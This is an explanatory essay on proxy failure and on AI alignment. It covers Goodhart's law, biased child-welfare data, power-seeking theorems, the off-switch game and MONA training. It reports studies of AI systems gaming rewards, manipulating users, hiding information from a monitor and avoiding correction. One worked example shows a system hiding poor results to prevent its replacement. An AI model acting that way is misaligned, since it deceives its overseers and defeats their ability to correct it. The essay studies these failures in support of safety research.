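Even a proxy that tracks the aim well can fail once a system maximises it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when governments use them for control, and people now apply Goodhart's law to any measure that becomes a target.

Suppose the council's schools give pupils between zero and four hours of reading drills a week. Each hour adds 2 points to the reading score. The benefit at age 35 from h hours a week is £600h − £50h². Each extra hour adds less benefit than the last because drills take time from other lessons and play, and the first hours replace the least useful activities.

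| Weekly hours of drills | Reading score | Benefit at 35 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | £0 |
| 2 | 104 | £1,000 |
| 4 | 108 | £1,600 |
| 6 | 112 | £1,800 |
| 12 | 124 | £0 |
| 15 | 130 | −£2,250 |

A system that can assign up to 15 hours of drills and is rewarded for the reading score will choose all 15, and leave each child £2,250 worse off than with no drills. An analyst couldn't have seen this in the old data, because no school had tried more than four hours. Across schools that give zero, one, two, three or four hours, the correlation between score and benefit is 0.99, so the analyst would reasonably conclude that the score is an excellent proxy.

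Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) analyse this pattern in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. When several valuable things compete for the same resources and the objective omits some of them, an optimiser takes resources from the omitted ones. Under fairly general conditions, the total value eventually falls, however good the early results were. They suggest that people keep revising the objective as the system works.

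Selection has a milder effect. If half of the variation in lesson plans' scores is luck, a plan that scores 10 points above average is really about 5 points better. The more plans the council tries, the more luck the winning score will include. Choosing the plan with the highest score is still sensible here, but the council will be disappointed if it expects the plan to do as well as it scored.

A proxy can also fail because people respond to it, as they do on online platforms. Parents who know that using county mental health services can raise their score have a reason to avoid treatment. If they did, the score would become a poorer guide to risk, and their children could be worse off.

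Language models show the same pattern. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained models to score highly on a reward model, which is software that rates answers in place of a person. They used a second, larger reward model to represent what people wanted. As training went on, the first score kept rising, while the second rose for a time and then fell. A council could watch for this by leaving some outcomes out of the objective and checking them regularly, but if it also chooses systems by those outcomes, they become targets too.

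### Outcomes that nobody recorded

The data can mislead even when the label is sensible and nobody is under pressure to improve it, partly because officials often see an outcome only for the people they acted on. Suppose a poor district and a rich district each produce 500 calls, 50 of them about a child in serious danger. Screeners investigate 300 randomly chosen calls from the poor district and 150 from the rich one, and a judge removes every endangered child they find. The records will show 30 removals in the poor district and 15 in the rich one. A model trained on all 1,000 calls will rate children in the poor district as twice as likely to be removed, although the danger is the same in both districts.

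Training the model only on calls that screeners investigated gives the right answer in this case, 10% in both districts. The 2019 version of the Allegheny model does this, using 45,801 of 82,211 records. But this method works only if nothing outside the records influenced the screeners' choices. If screeners in the rich district picked the callers who sounded most frightened, their 150 investigations might find 30 endangered children. The model would then estimate the risk there at 20%, twice the true figure.

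### Decisions that shape later data

Once a system is in use, its decisions affect the records its next version will learn from. Suppose a county's eastern and western districts have equal amounts of neglect, but by luck investigators find 60 of the first 100 cases in the east. If the county divides each year's visits in proportion to the previous year's cases, about 60% of the visits will go to the east and about 60% of the new cases will be found there, so every year the records will seem to confirm the system's forecast that the east has more neglect.

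*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) models a system that learns only from the crimes police discover. If one area has slightly more crime, the system in the model ends up sending police there every time. Giving less weight to discoveries in places police visit often can prevent this, but the agency must then record where police looked as well as what they found.

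Successful help can also distort the data. If families with high scores get good help and stay together, the new records will show many high-risk families whose children were not removed. The next model may then score their problems as harmless, just as a school model can classify pupils who had tutors as pupils who didn't need them. Recording who received help makes it possible to correct for this, and so does randomly varying the decision in borderline cases. A council with too few teaching places could allocate them by lottery, but a county could hardly decide at random whether to investigate when it believes a child is in danger.

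### People and facts missing from the records

Some people barely appear in the data. Allegheny's tool can't score a call when the county holds nothing beyond basic details, such as age and address, about anyone involved. Screeners then have to decide without a score, relying mostly on what the caller tells them. The developers left out school results at first because the county had agreements with only some school districts.

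Records also change meaning over time. The 2019 model dropped data on welfare benefits and most of the mental health fields because the systems that supplied them had changed and the new entries no longer matched the old. A model built to predict outcomes thirty years ahead will meet this problem many times, and it will also have to learn from children who grew up decades ago. The label can change meaning too. If judges become more reluctant to remove children, a score of 18 will mean something different even if families are the same.

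### Why a system may learn to change what people want

Asking people later how satisfied they are doesn't depend on what an agency happened to record. But a system rewarded for satisfaction can raise it either by giving people what they want or by changing what they want.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Most formal work on AI assumes that a person has one fixed reward function, which says how good each outcome is for her. Carroll and colleagues let it change, and let the system's actions affect the change. If θₜ stands for her preferences at step t, sₜ for the situation and aₜ for the system's action, then scoring the system on her satisfaction at each moment means maximising

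R(s₀, a₀; θ₀) + R(s₁, a₁; θ₁) + R(s₂, a₂; θ₂) + …

Since aₜ can influence θₜ₊₁, the system gains by moving her towards preferences that are easy to satisfy.

Take an app that chooses a pupil's activities for ten terms, with a rating from her each term. She enjoys science projects and would rate them 6 every term. She would rate quiz games with prizes only 2, but after two terms of them she would be hooked and rate them 9. The two plans have these total ratings:

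| Plan | Her preferences at the time | Her original preferences | Her final preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science projects | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Quiz games | 76 | 20 | 90 |

If an app is scored on her satisfaction, either at the time or at the end, it will get her hooked on the games. This can happen without any intention to manipulate her, because training reinforces whatever leads to higher ratings.

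Using her original preferences would prevent this. But suppose the second plan is reading novels, which she finds dull for two terms and then loves. The numbers in the table stay the same, so the rule that protected her from the games also stops her from learning to enjoy books. Because the ratings don't distinguish education from manipulation, somebody has to decide which changes in her preferences are good, and philosophers disagree about this.

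Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what a system should aim for when preferences can change, all of which either permit some harmful influence or are too cautious. One is based on how the person would have changed without the system, but school is largely meant to help children change. Under a stricter one, a plan is acceptable only if it looks better than doing nothing by all the preferences the person might have along the way. That would rule out the games and probably the novels. Looking less far ahead helps somewhat. A system that counts only this term's rating won't accept two bad terms to change her taste, but it won't persist with novels either.

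Later research found that the incentive also affects language models. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models to win approval from simulated users, and the models learned manipulative tactics. When only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify them and behaved normally with the rest, so the problem could easily go unnoticed in an average over all users. Simulated users may be easier to manipulate than real ones. But in 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered people, and said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

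These experiments cover short conversations, but a council that scored a system on people's satisfaction at age 35 would be rewarding it for thirty years of influence over the people who give the score.

### Who should set the goal

Experts are best placed to know what the data can support. Allegheny's developers saw that deaths were too rare to predict, and later that repeat calls were misleading. A public meeting would probably not have discovered either. But expertise in prediction doesn't settle what to predict. The ethical review the county commissioned concluded that it was hard to object to using the most accurate tool available, but it didn't ask whether signs of poverty should count as signs of danger. Experts also make policy without meaning to. The developers decided which facts about a family the tool would use by applying a statistical cut-off that they called "rather arbitrary".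 The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit of the tool, argues that such choices can determine whether a parent's diagnosis affects her chance of an investigation.

The people affected know things that the records omit, and they are the ones harmed by mistakes. Pandey and Saxena examined 22 documents on public uses of AI in three American places and found no sign that families scored by the Allegheny tool had helped design it. The county held six meetings, but the participants named in its process evaluation were mostly staff, service providers, advocacy groups and funders. Researchers interviewed parents and others separately, and the county's 2024 review reports their views, including that the money would do more good if it went directly to families. The review adds that the concerns "did not appear justified", but how to spend the money is a question of priorities that needed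 a fuller answer.

However, affected people disagree. A parent may oppose an investigation that their child needs, and the child can't come to the meeting. The people who attend may not be typical of those affected, and no one can yet consult the adults that today's five-year-olds will become. Consultation is therefore better for finding what a label misses than for deciding how much each outcome should count.

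Elected bodies can make that decision with some authority, because voters can remove them. In Oakland, California, the city council must consider the advice of a privacy commission and find that the benefits outweigh the costs before it approves surveillance technology. The debate therefore happens before the purchase, when the council can still refuse. But the commission has nine volunteer members and no full-time staff, and a lawsuit alleged that the police and the city's lawyers had withheld documents the commission had requested. Elected politicians also have reasons to prefer results that arrive before the next election, and a majority may care little about the few families that a tool scores.

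Elected members should probably make the final decision on the aim and the label, but only after experts have shown them what effect each candidate label would have. Obermeyer and colleagues' comparison is a good model, because a councillor needs no statistics to understand that Black patients get 14% of the places under one label and 27% under another. The council could publish a similar table for its extra teaching, showing which children would get places under labels based on exams, health or attendance, and ask parents and teachers who is missing before it votes.

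## Whether AI systems should pursue long-horizon goals

Once the council has chosen an aim for its programme, it could ask an AI system for forecasts and make the decisions itself, or it could give the system the aim and let it run the teaching for thirty years. In the second case, the system would have a long-horizon goal, one whose achievement depends on the state of the world long after the system acts. Some researchers want to keep very capable systems from having such goals because they expect those systems to gather resources and resist correction. Others think this argument leaves out an important step.

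### The argument and its premises

Suppose a system's only goal is high pay for the council's pupils at 35. It would be helped by a bigger budget, access to more schools, and nobody switching it off or changing its goal in year five. The same things would help a system whose goal was good health at 35, or a love of poetry. Philosophers call them convergent instrumental goals because they are useful for many different ends.

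The argument doesn't assume a survival instinct. A system "has a reason" to avoid shutdown if avoiding it would raise the expected score on its objective. To get from there to a serious danger, the argument needs several premises:

- Developers build systems that choose actions by how well they serve a goal.
- The goal depends on how the world turns out much later.
- Resources, freedom of action and continued operation help with most goals of that kind.
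- The system acts on this, and nothing else it values outweighs it.
- Developers can't reliably find and remove the tendency before they release the system.
- The system is capable enough to succeed, and its success leaves people much worse off.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends only the premise that power helps with most goals. Tarsney is unsure how hard it will be to give AI systems good goals. Most of the debate is about humans permanently losing control, but a council using an AI system would have a problem long before that if, for instance, the system hid poor results to protect its budget.

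### How the result depends on γ

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave the argument a mathematical form. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, receives a reward in each, and always follows the best possible policy. They define the power of a state s as how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

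POWER(s, γ) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here γ is the discount factor and V* is the highest expected total of discounted rewards from the current state, s, onwards. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s, because the agent can no longer affect it. The fraction at the front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is drawn uniformly at random from 0 to 1. A shutdown state, which the agent can never leave, has a power of 1/2, the average value of one draw. A state where the agent can either stay or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average value of the larger of two draws.

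A simple example shows why γ matters. An agent can shut down for good and receive a reward of x at every step. Or it can enter a corridor, receive h for one step, and then choose a room to stay in. If m is the highest reward in any of the rooms, shutting down is better when

x > (1 − γ)h + γm.

With random rewards, the chance that shutdown is the better choice is as follows.

| γ | 3 rooms | 99 rooms |
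|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 37.5% | 25.5% |
| 0.99 | 25.3% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 25% | 1% |

When the discount factor γ is 0, the agent compares only the next step, so the rooms make no difference. As γ rises, the rooms matter more, and with 99 of them there is almost always one the agent prefers to shutdown.

Turner and colleagues take any set of rewards and consider every way of shuffling them among the states, so they don't need to assume that rewards are random in this way. With three rooms and a shutdown state, there are 24 ways to arrange four different rewards, and only six put the highest one on shutdown. When γ is 1, this reasoning applies to many environments. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favour staying alive, including ones unlike the game's own score.

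For lower values of γ, the proofs require a strict symmetry, in which the options available after one action include a copy of all those available after the other. The corridor breaks this symmetry because the agent can't stay in it. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that when γ is close to 1, the best policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

If the council's system makes daily decisions, it needs a discount factor (γ) of about 0.99992 to value a benefit at age 35 as the Treasury would. A γ that high also gives the system more reason to stay in operation and keep its options open.

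The theorems describe optimal policies in small, fully observable environments, but trained systems are rarely optimal. Turner's later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to policies that systems learn through training.

### Power when the goal is unknown

Tarsney's version has no discount factor. His agent faces a series of choices and chance events that lead to one final outcome. It maximises expected utility, which is the average of its ratings of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The ratings are random, so every outcome is equally likely to get a high one. An agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over the outcomes.

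If one option offers everything another does and more, an agent picked at random is more likely to choose the first. If that option widens the possibilities in every direction, as extra money or computing power roughly might, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. Option A lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. Option B lets it raise the chance of any one to 50%, with about 17% for each of the others. An agent that rates three outcomes 1 and the fourth 0 can expect an average score of 1 from A and 0.83 from B. An agent that rates only one outcome 1 and the rest 0 can expect 0.33 from A and 0.5 from B. Predicting which option a random agent is more likely to prefer therefore requires knowing more about where its goals came from.

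Tarsney therefore thinks that the argument predicts behaviour best for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which would be useful for almost any goal. The argument is much less informative about an agent surrounded by others that can check it. A school system that answers to a council, parents and auditors is checked in this way, at least while they can still see what it is doing.

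### From what would help to what a system will do

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes the inference that a system will pursue power because power would help it achieve a goal. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. The argument for catastrophe depends on an even stronger claim, that many systems would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

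Thorstad accepts that training can produce unintended goals. In one experiment, an agent rewarded for seeing few dry tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head. But he points out that such examples often involve very simple systems, and that language models understand instructions much better. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, and it refused on moral grounds. The refusal is weak evidence, because models that reject shortcuts in hypothetical dilemmas have taken them in real coding tasks.

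Thorstad's objections to the theorems are stronger. Turner and colleagues show that agents tend to avoid shutdown, not that they would try to disempower anyone. The result also depends on how the model divides the world into states. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. By the same theorem, most reward functions now favour entering Dreamland. If agents really would enter it, the danger has an easy fix. If a sensible agent would instead treat all those states as much the same, counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

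He also objects to shuffling values at random, because AI training doesn't assign them that way. Neither does upbringing, even though a man who would rather help an old woman across the road than rob her could, in theory, have had the opposite values.

This is a good reason not to use the theorems as forecasts, but it doesn't show that training will produce safe goals. The bank example works only because Thorstad has other values. A language model may have learned similar values from human writing, but a system that maximises pay at 35 has only that objective unless its designers add others. Thorstad's objection is therefore least reassuring for a system built around a single year-30 outcome.

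### Accepting correction

Suppose the council reviews its teaching system each term and will replace its plan if the results look poor. By the system's own measure, the replacement would earn 1 point less every term from then on. Hiding the poor results would prevent this but cost 5 points now. The discounted gain from hiding them is

γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ).

Hiding the results is worthwhile for the system when γ is above 5/6, or about 0.83. The gain is 1 point at 0.5 but 99 at 0.99. If the attempt had only a 10% chance of working, the expected gain at 0.99 would still be 9.9 points, provided that failure carried no further penalty. The council may have good reasons to change the plan, but the system's measure doesn't include them.

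One remedy is to make the system uncertain about its objective, so that a correction gives it useful information. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, analyses this idea. Suppose a plan is equally likely to be worth 40 or −60 to the children, and the teachers can tell which. Going ahead is worth −10 on average, while letting the teachers decide is worth 20, because they will stop a bad plan.

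The reason to defer can disappear as the system grows more confident. If it is 95% sure the plan is good and thinks the teachers are wrong one time in ten, going ahead is worth 35 and asking them is worth 33.9. A system could easily become that confident over thirty years, whether or not it was right.

### A proposal to restrict long-term planners

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), a proposal in *Science*, would forbid developers to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents". Michael Cohen explained on the Center for AI Policy's podcast that the term covers algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer whichever plan they expect to serve a goal better over a long period.

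Cohen and colleagues start from a system that maximises its reward and knows that people might withhold it. If the system is capable enough and has the opportunity, it can secure its reward by removing people's control. On the podcast, Cohen added conditions, including that the system must be at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about the world and must consider that tampering with its source of reward might be worthwhile. He says the argument applies to one class of agents and isn't a prediction of which kinds people will build.

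Testing may not reveal the danger. If a test gives the system a real chance to escape control, the system may escape. If the chance is fake, a dangerous system that recognises this has reason to behave well during the test. Years of good results from weaker systems may therefore not show that a stronger one is safe. For this reason, the proposal relies on prohibiting such systems, backed by strict controls on the resources needed to build them and by mandatory reporting. Cohen would relax the rules once researchers could show that a system was safe.

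It is hard to say which systems the ban should cover. Cohen suggests using the amount of computation in training as a rough proxy for capability, and exempting systems that purely imitate people. He accepts that the ban would also stop some harmless systems. Chatbots are hard to classify because developers train them first to imitate text and then with reinforcement learning.

*Position* (2025), which also favours regulating agents, argues that computation is an insufficient measure and that rules should depend on how autonomously a system acts. Autonomy would be a better test of how much a system does without supervision, but it doesn't measure how distant the system's goals are either, because a system can work alone for hours without having a distant goal.

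Thorstad replies to such policies more generally, arguing that the level of political concern about existential risk from AI requires a correspondingly strong argument. He doesn't think the argument from power-seeking is strong enough. Cohen complains that many academics dismiss his reasoning as speculation without finding fault with it. Thorstad does identify a weak step, but it is least doubtful for systems that choose actions only to maximise reward, which are the systems Cohen's argument is about.

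A more practical difficulty is that the definition is very broad. Software that compares schedules for raising London's flood defences also ranks plans by their long-term results. It would be exempt from the ban only because of the words "sufficiently capable", which Cohen admits he can't yet define precisely.

### Putting the foresight in the overseer

Cohen has also designed a system that could be capable without having a reason to influence the distant future. It works with a person in a sealed room and counts only the reward it receives before the door opens. Anything that happens outside comes too late to affect that reward. But the system couldn't interact quickly with the economy.

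Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA). Training rewards each action on its own, while an overseer looks ahead and scores how useful the action seems for the future.

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the discounted total of present and later rewards. Purely myopic training counts only the reward for the current step, as if γ were 0. MONA adds the overseer's judgement and, at each step i, maximises

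Iᵢ + Aᵢ,

where Iᵢ is the immediate reward and Aᵢ is the overseer's approval of the action.

Suppose the council's system writes a reading test in the autumn and teaches the pupils in the spring. An overseer gives a thorough test 9 points and an easy one 5. The pupils' results later earn the system 60 points on the thorough test or 95 on the easy one. Under ordinary training with a γ of 1, the thorough test earns 69 points in total and the easy one 100, so the system learns to write the easy test. Under MONA, the choice of test is rewarded only with the overseer's 9 or 5 points, so the system learns to write the thorough one. The pupils' results still give it a reason to teach well in the spring.

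Farquhar and colleagues call the easy test a multi-step reward hack because it takes at least two steps working together to earn the undeserved reward. They prove that under MONA a system has no incentive to influence states or rewards after the current step. It still has an incentive to influence the approval itself, for example by persuading the overseer that a bad plan is good.

### What the experiments found

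Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three artificial settings, using the same rewards for both methods. In a programming task, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote test cases for a problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It earned a reward for writing correct tests, but not for making them thorough. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. It earned a high reward, but its programs did badly on a separate set of better tests. With MONA, it earned a lower reward but wrote better programs.

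The researchers trained ten models with each method. They told the model to act as a bad programmer at the start, because otherwise it had little left to learn, and they think this instruction subtly affected the training.

In another task, the model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from the rewritten text alone. In the invented data, nationality matched the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow matched it only 70% of the time. A second model monitored the rewritten text and penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned to encode nationality in a form that the monitor missed, and its performance fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality, and the change did not affect its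 performance.

(The penalty had little to do with this. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the results were much the same.)

The last setting was a simple grid where an agent earned a point for pushing a block into a hole in view of a camera. The designers wanted it to push in one block, but it could collect points for two by interfering with the camera. An agent trained with MONA didn't do this. Agents learned to cheat more often when training counted more steps ahead. When the researchers added errors to the approval scores, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with large errors, some horizon gave good results without cheating.

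These results show that MONA can remove a particular incentive when researchers know what the cheating looks like. Both language-model tasks had only two steps, so they are weak evidence about a programme with a thousand lessons.

### What MONA costs

The overseer has to score an action without seeing its results. In another loan experiment, the researchers let a fixed model finish each task and based the approval on its decision. The cheating returned because the model in training learned to influence the fixed model's decisions.

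This limits the system to plans whose value the overseer can recognise. When the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, it played a move that experts first took for a mistake and later considered brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would be very unlikely to learn such a move. A system can still do better than its overseer, because judging a plan is usually easier than inventing one.

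"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" describes several ways to produce the overseer's approval, which balance safety and performance differently. In the most cautious, the overseer approves an action only if it would help her finish the task herself. A less restrictive overseer judges how useful the action would be if the system continued the task. She could also consult a prediction market or a research team, but then she has to trust them. If she waits for the real outcome and bases her approval on it, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

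A compromise is to count real rewards for the next M steps and let approval cover the rest:

Iᵢ + γIᵢ₊₁ + … + γᴹIᵢ₊ᴹ + Aᵢ₊ᴹ₊₁.

A larger M usually improves performance but leaves more room for cheating.

MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as flattering a user or writing a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. It also can't guarantee that a system has no long-horizon goals. Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that a system trained myopically might still learn to plan ahead for goals of its own. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA removes only the incentive that comes from training.

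Liang and colleagues took the opposite approach in 2025, proposing that overseers see the simulated results of a model's answers before scoring them, to reduce flattery. Farquhar and colleagues warn that this kind of hindsight can bring back multi-step cheating, and prefer to address flattery by other means. They leave open which form of approval works best in realistic settings, and have published the code for their grid experiment. They don't recommend MONA for current systems and would improve monitoring first.

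### Three designs for the council's programme

The council could use a system that predicts and reports, one trained on approval of each step, or one that maximises the outcome in year 30. Suppose there are three plans for next year's class, and the last of these systems measures the outcome by average pay at age 35 among pupils still in the council's records.

| Plan | True benefit per child | Benefit teachers expect | Gain in recorded pay |
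|---|---|---|---|
| More reading practice | £1,800 | £1,800 | £1,800 |
| An unfamiliar teaching method | £3,000 | £500 | £3,000 |
| Moving struggling pupils to schools elsewhere | −£500 | −£500 | £6,000 |

**Predicting and reporting.** This system needs evidence from trials or early measurements about what each plan would change, and it needs officials who will read its reports critically. It might report a reliable £1,800 for reading practice and a range of £0 to £6,000 for the unfamiliar method. The council could then try the new method on half a class and perhaps find the £3,000 plan. The system's developers should score its forecasts against results that already exist, which it can't influence. If they instead reward it when officials take its advice, it will learn to persuade the officials.

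A well-trained forecaster can still fail if its evidence is wrong or thirty years out of date. Officials may also ignore a good forecast, or accept a bad one because it looks precise. But the council can correct this system fairly easily, because the system isn't scored on whether anyone follows its plan.

**Approval of each step.** The council would need teachers who can judge a plan before seeing its results, and steps small enough for them to understand. The system could then handle far more decisions than officials could make from reports, such as each pupil's lessons for the week. In the table, the system chooses reading practice. It avoids moving pupils away, which the teachers can see is harmful, but it also rules out the best plan, so each child misses out on £1,200 of possible benefit.

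The system will repeat the teachers' mistakes. If they believe that higher reading scores always mean a better life at 35, they will approve too many drills. They need to learn from long-run evidence, preferably from trials the system didn't run. Otherwise, they could approve a plan for the next class because it produced misleading results in the last one.

A design that maximises the year-30 outcome needs a measure of a good life at 35 that stays valid when the system optimises hard for it, and decades of data or a very good simulation to train on. It could achieve the most, because it might find methods that no teacher would think of. But here it chooses to move pupils away, because those who leave no longer lower the average. If moving them were impossible, it would choose the £3,000 plan that the teachers undervalue.

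The council could rule that plan out once someone noticed it, but it would have to anticipate the next one too. The system would also have a reason to prevent any change to its measure that would lower its expected score in year 30. The first real results would arrive only after 30 years.

For now, the council would do best to use forecasts for decisions about the whole programme. It could add approval-based training for weekly lesson plans if teachers had time to check them. Reading 200 plans a week at five minutes each would take almost 17 hours, and a teacher who skimmed them would approve whatever looked good at a glance.
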